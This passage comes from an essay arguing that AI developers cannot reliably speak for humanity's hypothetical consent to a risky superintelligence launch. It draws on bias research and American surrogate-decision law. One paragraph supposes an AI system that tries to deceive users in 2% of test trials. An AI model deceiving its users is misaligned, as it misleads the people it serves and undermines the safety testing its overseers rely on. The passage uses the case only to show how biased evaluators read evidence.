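Bostrom discusses the view that a human life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so that further years add little. He accepts that this view would favour a significantly later launch, but he suspects that people who hold it are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People deciding on their behalf underestimated how much the patients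 wanted to keep their time. This is good evidence that younger people shouldn't assume the old are ready to die, but very little evidence about how people would value another thousand years of life.

A proxy might rely on what people would think afterwards, since someone who doubts that she wants 1,400 years may be delighted once she has them. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* shows why this is unreliable. It describes a person who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single, so he will disfavor either choice after making it. Someone who had lived for centuries might likewise pity her short-lived former self, who might have been appalled by what she would become. Asking people afterwards is also biased, because nobody would be left to regret a launch that killed everyone.

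Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. A curious person might then accept superintelligence and a contented one might refuse it. Neither would be making a mistake that more information could correct.

### Someone who objects on principle

A woman who knows the evidence on AI risk might believe that people must never create a mind that could rule over them. She would refuse to consent to the launch of such a mind even if it were certain to be safe and to cure every disease, so there is no risk threshold below which she would accept it.

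A proxy who thinks an objector is mistaken has to say which fact she has missed. She may be assuming, for instance, that any superintelligence would have to govern people, when it might be possible to build one that only answers scientific questions. If learning this would lead her to drop her objection, the proxy can fairly correct the belief. But if she would also object to that system because she fears what it might become, information about its design might not change her mind.

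The proxy could instead say that her conviction would fade if she vividly imagined the lives that superintelligence might save. Perhaps it would, and by Brandt's test the conviction would then be irrational. But people can also lose convictions through exhaustion or temptation, so a conviction that would fade isn't necessarily mistaken. Enoch's weak-willed Christian Scientist would ask for a blood transfusion if he were awake, but that doesn't settle how the doctor should treat his faith.

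Theories of a person's good make her objection easy to overlook. Sobel notes that they traditionally allow that some of a person's desires, even informed ones, have no connection with her own good, which leaves room for knowing self-sacrifice. The launch might therefore be good for her even though she would refuse it. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) asks whether well-being is what we should promote on someone's behalf when we take her into account morally. Whatever the general answer, someone who claims to know what she would consent to can't ignore her moral reasons for refusing.

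If the proxy treats her principle as an error and otherwise gives her Bostrom's assumptions, her threshold rises to 97% and she would accept the launch. If he respects the principle, she refuses at any level of risk, so not every informed person would agree. The proxy could still claim that most would, but he would then have to find out how many people share her principle and how many of them would keep it after learning more.

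He could also compromise by treating the principle as equivalent to losing P years of life. On Bostrom's other assumptions, her threshold would be 1 − (40 + P)/1400, or about 61% if P were 500. This might suit someone who dislikes the idea of superintelligence but would accept it to save her child. It misdescribes a woman who would refuse whatever the benefits, because it implies that a large enough benefit would change her mind, which she denies.

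Respecting principles can also produce consent that most people would find alarming. Häggström mentions people who favour AI replacing the human race. One of them might accept a launch that was certain to kill everyone, provided that the AI went on to do something worthwhile. A proxy who respects the woman's refusal as a commitment but dismisses this person's agreement as an error needs a better reason than finding her principle more sympathetic.

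## How a developer's own stake can enter the answer

A proxy has to assume what beliefs, risk attitude and values the informed person would have, and he knows his own best. If he works for a developer, he may also stand to gain a great deal from a successful launch. This can affect his answer even if he is honest. Psychologists have found several ways in which a person's position can shape what he thinks about other people and the evidence.

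### Assuming that other people would choose the same

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 320 Stanford undergraduates to imagine one of four situations. In one, you tell a stranger outside a supermarket that you like shopping there, then learn that a crew has filmed you and wants to use the film in a commercial. The students estimated how many of their peers would agree, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree thought 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would agree. Across the four situations, students thought a choice was about 17 percentage points more common if it was their own.

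The researchers then asked 80 students to actually walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would do it, and those who refused estimated 33%, so both groups thought most people would make the same choice they had.

In another of the studies, 80 students answered questions about themselves and estimated how students in general would answer. Some of the largest gaps between estimates were on predictions. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within ten years thought 63% of students expected it, while those who didn't expect it thought 35% did. A developer who is confident about what AI will do is also making a prediction, and may easily assume that others would share it.

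Ross and colleagues also found that people tend to infer more about someone's personality from a choice unlike their own. Students who refused to wear the sign drew much stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who agreed than about someone who refused. A developer who would take the AI gamble might likewise attribute a refusal to an anxious temperament, and then "correct" it as unreasonable caution.

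Researchers later found the same basic effect when they repeated the supermarket story and one about a speeding ticket with more than 7,000 people each. The gaps were 26 and 24 points, compared with 18 and 20 in the original.

Some of this is sensible, because your own choice is evidence about what other people would choose. Suppose you think every split between yes and no in a group is equally likely. If you then learn that one randomly chosen member would say yes, your best estimate of the share who would say yes rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The same reasoning applies if that member is you. The sandwich-board gap is no larger than this reasoning would justify. But a developer isn't a randomly chosen person, so his own answer is much weaker evidence about everyone else's. Later experiments also found that people kept relying on their own answers even when they had statistics about others.

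### How a personal gain moves the threshold

Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to the 40 that people have left, without changing the quality of most people's lives. By Bostrom's formula, the launch is worth a risk of up to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Now suppose that success would also make the proxy's own life three times as good, because he would be rich and powerful. His threshold is

1 − 40/(3 × 60) ≈ 78%.

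If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, launching is a good bet for the developer and a bad one for almost everyone else. If he acts as their proxy and assumes they would accept the same risk he would, he will conclude that they would accept up to a 78% chance of catastrophe, when they would actually accept only up to 33%.

Knowing that he is unusual might not help much. If he realizes that other people would gain less, but imagines that their lives would become twice as good, he will still set their threshold at 67%. Each further increase in quality changes the threshold less, so halving the imagined improvement removes only a quarter of the error.

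The size of the error also depends on what else the launch would bring. If everyone who survived could expect to live 1,400 years, they would accept a very high risk, and the proxy's extra gain would barely affect the answer. The extra gain can matter more if people can wait. In the earlier example, ten years of research would cut the risk to 10%, and launching now was better only if the present risk was below about 29%. If the proxy's quality of life would triple after any successful launch, now or later, his threshold rises only to about 30%. But if a rival would win the race while he waited, he would get his extra gain only by launching now, and his threshold would rise to 76%.

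| Proxy's quality of life after success | Threshold if success brings 60 years | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if waiting is possible but costs him his extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now (like everyone else) | 33% | 97% | 29% |
| 20% better | 44% | 98% | 41% |
| Twice as good | 67% | 99% | 65% |
| Three times as good | 78% | 99% | 76% |

Tripling is an assumption, probably a generous one for someone already rich. But even a 20% improvement moves two of the three thresholds by more than ten points. Judging by the last column, a developer's interest in being first may distort his answer more than his interest in superintelligence existing at all.

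The sums at stake can be very large. Someone who owned one ten-thousandth of a developer worth $1 trillion would have shares worth $100 million.

A developer can also have a stake that isn't financial. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that relying on AI companies for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgment about a primary one. They add that such conflicts can also come from relationships or politics, and that people may be unaware of them. A founder who has spent ten years telling friends and recruits that AI will save lives would find it painful to conclude that most people don't want it, even if he owned no shares.

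### Who becomes a developer

Even if a stake never changed anyone's mind, developers might still be unrepresentative because of who chooses the job. People who think superintelligence will probably kill everyone, or who see little benefit in it, are less likely to help build it.

Suppose a third of the people in a field put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, a third at 10% and a third at 50%. If 60% of the first group, 30% of the second and 10% of the third are willing to join a developer, the average estimate among those willing is about 9%, compared with 20% in the whole field. This gap comes entirely from who is willing to join, without anyone misreading the evidence or changing their beliefs to suit an employer. A proxy at the developer who asked colleagues what well-informed people think would therefore get a figure less than half the field's average.

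Competition between developers adds to this. Suppose launching would be a mistake, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom and two co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The company that launches will tend to be the most optimistic one, and its leaders may also be the ones who argue that everyone would have agreed.

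Some people join a developer because they are worried about the danger and want careful people to do the work, so selection doesn't always favour those who think the danger is small. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is higher than the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the two questions differed. Selection may have more effect on how cautious developers are and how much benefit they expect. People who start risky companies are probably less cautious than average, and a person who takes the danger seriously but builds AI anyway presumably expects very large benefits.

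### What staff and the public expect from AI

An Anthropic survey shows how far a developer's staff can differ from the public in their expectations of AI. In August 2026, the company asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

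The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Part of the difference may come from experience. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. According to the Korean summary, when the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff.

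A developer could fairly say that this supports idealization. If staff expect more because they have seen more, then a better-informed public might move towards their view. But staff also have unusual jobs, and a programmer whose work AI has transformed may overestimate what it will do for a nurse. The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much comes from staff generalizing from their own work.

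The survey is most relevant to beliefs about AI's benefits, and none of these answers is an estimate of danger. It doesn't show that staff think a launch would be safer than the public does, because a person who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries may fear it more for that reason. Even a large difference in beliefs about benefits can have little effect on how much risk someone would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that one person puts the chance of gaining 1,400 years at 39% and another at 91%, and that each otherwise expects 40 years. Their thresholds for acceptable risk are 93% and 97%. The thresholds would differ much more if one person put the chance at a few per cent and the other thought it negligible.

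The public shares some of the developers' hopes. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than any other hope. A proxy who says that people want better medicine therefore has evidence beyond their own hopes. But the most common fears were losing jobs (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%). A calculation of life-years doesn't count either of these separately, and a proxy whose job is to build AI may not think to add them.

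### Reading the evidence from one side

Taking a side can change how people interpret the same facts, according to experiments reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). The researchers randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver after an accident. Both sides received the same case file and predicted what a real judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice as much as the defendants'.

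The participants had good reasons to be accurate, since they earned money or course credit for a close guess and lost money to legal fees if they failed to settle. In their review of this research, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They found a similar bias in judgments of fairness, including in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

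*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy on 98 business students. Half of the pairs read the case file and negotiated. In the other half, both sides first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the pairs that made no lists, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than defendants did, and 35% failed to settle. The difference was under $5,000 in the pairs that did, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier research, telling people about the bias hadn't helped. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

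Later evidence is weaker. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier version of the experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs settled less often if they learned their roles before reading the case file rather than afterwards. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. They still consider the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements.

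If the effect is real, the order matters for AI too, because developers usually have their role before they read the safety evidence. If a system tries to deceive its users in 2% of test trials, an employee with shares may notice that it didn't try in the other 98%, and that the test caught the attempts. A critic may notice that a system used by a billion people would deceive many of them. Each could honestly think that an informed person would see it the same way.

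Making a case in public may add to the problem. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes how arguments people have made in one role come to mind more easily in the next. For example, an auditor who has told a client that her firm can help it succeed may later judge the client's prospects too favourably. Likewise, a chief executive who has spent months telling investors about cures for cancer will easily recall those arguments when he asks what an informed person would want.

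The experiment also suggests that a proxy could try writing down the best reasons an informed person would have to refuse. It is less clear that this would work for someone whose fortune and life's work are at stake. The students were playing a role for half an hour, and some may simply have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

### Guessing how cautious strangers are

People's predictions about risk attitudes don't follow the false consensus effect exactly. Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, asked 99 students at the University of Chicago to choose between a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing and a sure sum that ranged from $400 to $1,600. The students also predicted what a stranger would choose, assuming the stranger was like most American college students. They were quite cautious but expected the stranger to be noticeably bolder, and the same thing happened when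 the choices were about paying fines.

Offering money for accurate predictions didn't remove this error, but making the other person vivid instead of abstract did. A second study showed this in a college dining hall, where some students predicted the choices of whoever was sitting nearest to them and others predicted the choices of students in general. Hsee and Weber suggest that people feel their own dread of a risk but struggle to imagine a stranger's, so they assume the stranger cares more about the average outcome.

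*Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* reports four later studies that support this. People correctly predicted whether others would be cautious or bold, but underestimated how cautious or bold they would be.

Eight billion strangers are about as abstract as a group of people can be. Suppose that a proxy and the people he speaks for all value extra years according to the earlier curve with a γ of 0.9, and would therefore accept a risk of up to 30% for 1,400 years of life. If he imagines that the others are only half as cautious, with a γ of 0.45, he will conclude that they would accept a risk of up to 86%. The experiments involved small or imaginary sums of money, so the error might be different when the outcome is death.

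A proxy with no stake in AI could also mispredict what people would consent to, just as relatives who speak for patients have trouble predicting what the patients want. But a developer's stake makes the mistake harder to catch, because the developer has more reason to recheck a calculation that suggests everyone would refuse than one that suggests everyone would agree.

### Why admitting the interest may not help

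An obvious remedy is for the developer to declare his stake and let the audience judge. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this kind of remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw several jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated their value with suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars more closely.

When the experimenters paid advisers for the accuracy of participants' estimates, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if participants guessed too high suggested about $20 when participants didn't know about this arrangement and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 when participants didn't know and $14 when the advisers had no conflict.

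Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel they have given fair warning. Participants could not tell how much to discount the advice. The public would face the same problem if a developer admitted owning shares and then said that informed people would accept a 78% risk. If the right figure were 33%, the public could not work that out from the admission.

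Unlike an anonymous student giving advice about coins, a developer has a reputation to protect, and rivals and journalists can challenge what he says. That should restrain him more when he makes claims about test results, which other people can check, than when he describes what an imaginary person would accept.

### In the developers' defence

Developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that they don't care whether AI is safe, and it gives them a strong reason to estimate the danger correctly, but it doesn't show that they would judge other people's thresholds accurately. The proxy with a threshold of 78% already counts his own death as a complete loss, and he still accepts more risk than others because he has more to win.

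A conflict of interest doesn't make a belief false. A surgeon earns money from operations, but many of her patients need them. Critics who dismiss a developer's arguments because he is rich haven't found a mistake in them. If he presents evidence about what superintelligence could do for medicine, other people can examine it.

People also should not dismiss developers' high expectations of AI as wishful thinking, because other forecasters have sometimes underestimated its progress. In the earlier forecasting tournament, the median specialist expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in about 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025.

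That is some reason to trust developers' views on how capable AI will become, and perhaps on how much good it could do. It is a much weaker reason to trust their views on the chance of catastrophe, because accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views on existential risk. It is no evidence that developers know how much risk other people would accept.

Developers can also be suspected of exaggerating the danger. Jecker and colleagues raise conflicts of interest partly to question technology leaders who warn of extinction, because such warnings draw attention away from present harms. If the same stake can explain why one developer plays down the danger and another plays it up, nobody can tell from the stake alone which way to adjust the estimate.

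Critics of AI can also project their own stakes onto others. Suppose an illustrator expects a launch to extend her remaining life from 40 years to 60, but also to destroy her career and make her life a quarter worse. The highest risk she would accept is 1 − 40/(0.75 × 60), or 11%. If she assumes that everyone shares this threshold, she will say that informed people would refuse a 20% risk, although the people in the original example would accept up to 33%. The most worried participants in the forecasting tournament made a similar mistake.

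Some critics also have careers and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Jecker and colleagues describe charities set up to promote longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and note that the technology industry helps fund the movement. These stakes are usually much smaller than a founder's, and Nielsen notes that some critics gave up fortunes. But someone who has given up a fortune for a belief may also find that belief hard to abandon.

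## How medicine decides for patients who cannot speak

Relatives who decide for an unconscious patient often have stakes of their own. They may expect to inherit her money, or find it unbearable to watch her suffer. Since the 1970s, American courts have worked out rules for surrogates, the people whom medicine or law recognizes as proxies for patients who cannot decide. The main rule is substituted judgment, under which a surrogate decides as the patient would have decided.

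The standard originally concerned money. In 1816 an English court allowed a gift from the estate of a man who had lost his mental capacity to someone he had no duty to support. *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977) recounts that the court tried to act on the motives that would have moved the man.

### The steps

Before anyone can decide for a patient, someone has to show that she can't decide for herself. *Matter of Conroy*, a 1985 ruling by the New Jersey Supreme Court, requires clear and convincing proof that the patient cannot make the particular medical decision and will not regain the ability. At least two doctors with relevant expertise must have examined her. Already having a guardian isn't enough proof, because a person who can't manage her affairs may still be able to decide about an operation.

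The next step is to choose the surrogate, who may be someone the patient appointed in advance, a close relative, or a court-appointed guardian. Under *Matter of Conroy*, a judge must examine how well an existing guardian knows the patient, as well as the guardian's motives and any conflict of interest.

The surrogate then gathers evidence of what the patient would want. The best evidence is a written directive, but her spoken instructions, religious beliefs, past medical choices and reactions to other people's treatment also count. A position she considered carefully and held for years counts much more than an offhand remark she made when young and healthy.

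The Massachusetts ruling *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981) requires judges to give great weight to a preference that someone expressed while competent. A judge can set it aside only after finding that the person lacked capacity when expressing it, or would not stand by it on reflection in the new circumstances. A defender of AI development might like the second exception, since it allows for people who would change their minds, but the preference stands until a judge makes that finding.

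Before deciding, the surrogate must have at least as much medical information as a competent patient would expect. Most decisions involve only the surrogate and the doctor. If the stakes are high or the family disagrees, an ethics committee, a public official or a court may review the decision.

### From Quinlan to Wendland

Five American cases show how much proof courts have demanded before letting a surrogate refuse life-prolonging treatment.

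| Patient | What the court required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karen Quinlan, 1976 | The family's best judgment of her choice, and agreement from doctors and an ethics committee that she had no reasonable hope of recovering awareness | Her father could proceed |
| Joseph Saikewicz, 1977 | A judge's finding that he himself would have declined treatment | No chemotherapy |
| Claire Conroy, 1985 | Clear proof that she would have refused, or proof that treatment was causing her severe suffering | Too little evidence |
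| Nancy Cruzan, 1990 | Clear and convincing evidence of her own wishes, under Missouri's rule | Too little evidence |
| Robert Wendland, 2001 | Clear and convincing evidence that stopping was his wish or in his best interest | Too little evidence |

Karen Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. Her father asked to have her respirator removed. In *In re Quinlan*, the New Jersey judges found her past remarks to friends too weak to show what she would have chosen. They let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" instead, partly because the judges believed the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice.

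The court's reasoning in the Quinlan case resembles the argument that informed people would accept the risk from AI, because the court used what nearly everyone would want as evidence of what one person who could not speak would want. But the case was easy, because the judges thought Quinlan would never be aware of anything again and knew of no large minority who would want to live that way.

Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a mental age of under three and had lived in state institutions for more than fifty years when he developed a fatal leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to 13 months. Most people who can choose accept it, but a court approved a decision not to treat him. Justice Liacos wrote for the court that what most people choose doesn't settle what an individual would choose.

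Patients who accept chemotherapy know why they are suffering and what they hope to gain. Saikewicz would have understood neither, and doctors would probably have had to restrain him. Liacos therefore suggested asking whether most people would accept treatment if they knew only that strangers would take them somewhere unfamiliar and hurt them, for a benefit they could not comprehend. A proxy who cites a survey about AI should likewise check that respondents were asked about a comparable situation, since people who would accept an experimental drug for their own cancer have not thereby accepted a risk to everyone else's children.

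The ruling's weakness is that Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about medical treatment. The judges had to imagine what he would choose if he were competent but took his actual incompetence into account, and it is hard to see whose wishes that choice would reflect. In *Matter of Conroy*, the New Jersey court called it "naive to pretend" that a surrogate is serving a patient's self-determination when there is no adequate proof of what the patient wanted.

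Claire Conroy was an elderly nursing-home resident with severe and permanent mental and physical impairments. Her guardian wanted to remove her feeding tube. The court set out three tests, any one of which would be enough:

- Under the subjective test, it must be clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment.
- Under the limited-objective test, there must be some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused, and the pain of living with the treatment must markedly outweigh the pleasure she still gets from life.
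- Under the pure-objective test, no evidence of her wishes is necessary, but her pain must be so severe and unavoidable that treating her would be inhumane.

Conroy had "scorned medicine" and tried to refuse hospital, but the judges did not think this clearly showed that she would refuse the tube. They also did not know how much pain she was in. They decided that the court had been wrong to disregard Quinlan's remarks to her friends, because evidence about what the particular patient would choose was more relevant than what an average or reasonable person would choose.

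The Cruzan case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1990. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since an accident. About a year before the accident, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases, and its courts found the remark insufficient. The justices held that the Constitution allowed Missouri to set this standard, but they did not require other states to adopt it.

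Their main reason was that a wrongful death cannot be corrected, while new evidence or a medical advance may later allow someone to correct a decision that wrongly kept a patient alive. The state may therefore place more of the risk of error on the people who want the irreversible step. New evidence soon changed the outcome in Cruzan's own case. Later in 1990, a Missouri judge heard from new witnesses and allowed her parents to stop the feeding.

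The justices accepted that the parents loved their daughter. But they noted that close relatives may not want to see a life they consider hopeless continue, a feeling the justices called "not at all ignoble" but "not entirely disinterested". The parents' view would not necessarily match their daughter's.

Robert Wendland's case was harder because he was conscious. After a truck accident he could sometimes catch a ball and follow simple instructions, but he could not speak or feed himself. His wife, Rose, asked to stop his tube feeding, and his mother and sister objected. Rose, his brother and his daughter recalled him saying he would not want to live in a badly disabled state.

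In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (Werdegar, 2001), a unanimous California Supreme Court ruled against Rose. Robert had not described the condition he ended up in, and one of the conversations about his wishes took place after a bout of drinking. When a doctor questioned him using a board with "yes" and "no" buttons, he gave plausible answers to several questions but did not answer when asked whether he wanted to die. The trial judge had found that Rose acted in good faith, but that was not enough. The judge reasoned that when someone proposes to end a conscious person's life, the court should ask the proposer "why?" rather than ask the objector "why not?"

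Werdegar limited the ruling to conscious patients who had left no formal instructions and appointed nobody to decide for them. Its high standard of proof does not apply to the great majority of medical decisions guardians make.

### Best interests

The pain-based tests in *Matter of Conroy* are versions of the best-interests standard, which bases the decision on what would be good for the patient. Courts use it when they can't establish what she would have chosen. Using it is more honest than inventing her wishes, but it gives the decision-maker's values more influence. *Conroy* tries to limit that influence by confining the assessment to the patient's pain and enjoyment. The surrogate may not consider her value to society or decide that a life as limited as hers isn't worth living.

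In England and Wales, the main standard is the patient's best interests. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. They must also take all practicable steps to help her decide, and may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her decision.

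Anyone who then decides for her must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for her. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the decider must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. This approach often leads to the same answer as substituted judgment, but the decider is openly judging what is best for her overall and treats her likely choice as one part of that judgment.

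A developer could similarly defend a launch with Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, but could not then present the launch as people's own decision.

### When the decider's side stands to gain

Organ donation is the closest medical parallel to a developer's conflict of interest, because the surrogate may badly want an operation that has no medical benefit for the donor.

Tommy Strunk, aged 28, was dying of kidney disease. His brother Jerry, 27, had a mental age of about six and lived in a state hospital. Jerry was the only suitable donor in the family, and their mother asked the Kentucky courts to authorize the transplant. The judges allowed it by four votes to three in *Strunk v. Strunk* (Osborne, 1969).

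Osborne cited the old English cases on substituted judgment. In one from 1840, an earl had lost his reason, and a judge granted a pension to his elderly servant. There was no evidence that the earl had planned it, but the judge was satisfied that the earl would have approved.

But the Kentucky decision depended mainly on Jerry's own interests. He relied heavily on his brother Tommy, and the lower courts found that losing Tommy would harm him more than losing a kidney. The court also cited estimates that the donor's immediate risk of death was about 0.05%, with a further long-term risk of 0.07%. Doctors compared the added risk to that of driving 16 miles every working day.

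The dissenting judges thought predictions of psychological trauma were very uncertain. They pointed out that Tommy could have received a kidney from a less compatible donor or a dead one, though with a lower chance of success. They would have required conclusive proof of a significant benefit to Jerry. Jerry's court-appointed guardian had opposed the request throughout.

In his survey of the law, Liacos explained the result by saying that because both brothers would benefit, the court could presume Jerry would agree. The judges inferred Jerry's consent from the benefit, so the imagined consent added little. Liacos also mentioned a similar case in which a Massachusetts judge refused to use substituted judgment, mainly because of potential conflicts of interest.

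The Illinois Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Curran v. Bosze* (1990). A father wanted his three-year-old twins tested as possible bone marrow donors for their half-brother, who had leukaemia, but their mother refused. The court would not apply substituted judgment, because nobody could know what such young children would decide if they were competent. It asked instead whether donating would be in the twins' best interests. This required a parent who consented after learning the risks, a caretaker who could support the children emotionally, and an existing close relationship with the recipient. The twins had met their half-brother only twice, and the court refused the request.

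A developer might compare himself to the Strunks' mother because he can also point to benefits for the people who would bear the risk. But the courts didn't take her word for the benefit to Jerry, and the danger to him was very small, whereas a 10% risk of death would be more than 80 times the combined estimate for a kidney donor. The Illinois judges let the boy go without a possible cure, even though the twins faced little physical danger, because the twins themselves would not have benefited.

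### Keeping interested people out of the decision

Hospitals and legislatures have tried to prevent some conflicts of interest. California generally bars the doctor in charge of a patient's care, and employees of the hospital treating her, from acting as her surrogate unless they are related to her. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law on organ donation that most US states have adopted, bars a doctor who attends a donor's death or determines its time from taking part in removing or transplanting the organs. Federal rules also require transplant centres to give living donors an independent advocate.

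Other safeguards bring in people from outside. *Matter of Conroy* required two doctors with no ties to the nursing home or the attending doctor to confirm the patient's condition. A state ombudsman had to investigate every proposal to end treatment as possible abuse and agree to it before anyone could act. If the decision relied on either pain-based test, the family also had to agree.

Liacos gave the final decision to a judge and required the patient's court-appointed guardian to present every reasonable argument for prolonging his life, so that the judge would hear those arguments even if everyone favoured stopping treatment. Some doctors complained that this let judges usurp the role of physicians, a view that *Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (1987) considers too narrow. The New Jersey court had preferred an ethics committee because going to court each time would be "impossibly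 cumbersome". It also hoped a committee would screen out cases in which relatives or doctors had unworthy motives.

Outside review can fail if the reviewers hear only one side. In Wendland's case, the 20-member ethics committee unanimously approved Rose's decision without speaking to his mother or sister. His mother found out later, apparently from an anonymous phone call. In the Cruzan case, the guardian appointed to represent Nancy agreed with her parents that the feeding should stop. The U.S. Supreme Court did not criticize him for this, but took it as a sign that such hearings may not test the evidence as thoroughly as a real dispute would.

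None of these rules excludes everyone with a stake, since that would rule out most families. Relatives may inherit or grieve, but they usually know the patient, and many patients would want them to decide. An AI developer also has a stake, but he doesn't know the people he speaks for, and hardly any of them chose him.

### How well surrogates predict

Even relatives who know the patient well are often wrong about what treatment the patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across nearly 20,000 comparisons, the surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did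 not reliably help.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to accept or refuse a treatment, and her surrogate predicts correctly 68% of the time, whichever she would choose. If he says she would accept, there is a 68% chance that he is right. That falls far short of the clear and convincing standard, which California courts describe as evidence that leaves "no substantial doubt". If a second, independent surrogate agreed, the chance would rise to 82%. But the judgments of two family members are rarely independent, and the same is true of two executives at the same company.

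*Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), by Angela Fagerlin and colleagues, examines how surrogates' own wishes can distort their predictions of what someone else would want. The study included 60 students who predicted a parent's wishes and 361 older patients whose chosen surrogates predicted theirs. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves, and their predictions were closer to those wishes than to the wishes of the person they were predicting for.

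Surrogates who projected their own wishes onto a patient were right when the two happened to want the same thing, but most of the errors came from surrogates who projected a preference the patient did not share. These surrogates were predicting for a parent, a spouse or a close friend, and had nothing to gain from the answer. An AI developer who predicts for strangers has much less information to help him correct for his own preferences.

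### Statistical and language-model predictors

If surrogates are right only two-thirds of the time, a computer might predict patients' wishes more accurately. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys to find what people like the patient wanted in similar circumstances, and give the result to the surrogate as evidence. Earlier studies had suggested that simple rules based on what most patients want could be about as accurate as relatives.

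Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would adapt a large language model to each patient, using material such as her own writing and records of her past choices. Its prediction of her answer would therefore not rely only on what similar people want. This fits substituted judgment better, but it requires a great deal of private information, and a patient's emails may reveal little about how she would feel on a ventilator.

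Victoria Nolan and colleagues tested a simpler use of language models in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions* (2024). They invented 50 incapacitated patients who needed urgent decisions, wrote several descriptions of each patient's values and asked a model for recommendations. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The model did best when the values were written as a short narrative. Since the patients were fictional, the study could not measure whether a real person would have agreed.

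Accuracy can also be misleading. If 70% of patients would accept a treatment, a program that always predicts "accept" is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but it is wrong about every patient who would refuse. Many critics object to relying on such predictions because belonging to a group is not a person's reason for choosing anything. Defenders reply that a patient may care more about getting the treatment she wants than about how others worked out what she wants, and that she could say in advance whether she wants a predictor consulted.

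Someone could give a similar program full information about the risks of AI and have it simulate what the public would say. Checking its answers would require fully informing some people and asking them. If an AI developer used its own model, outsiders would have good reason to distrust a result that suited the developer, because the developer would have trained the model that produced it.

### Research on people who cannot consent

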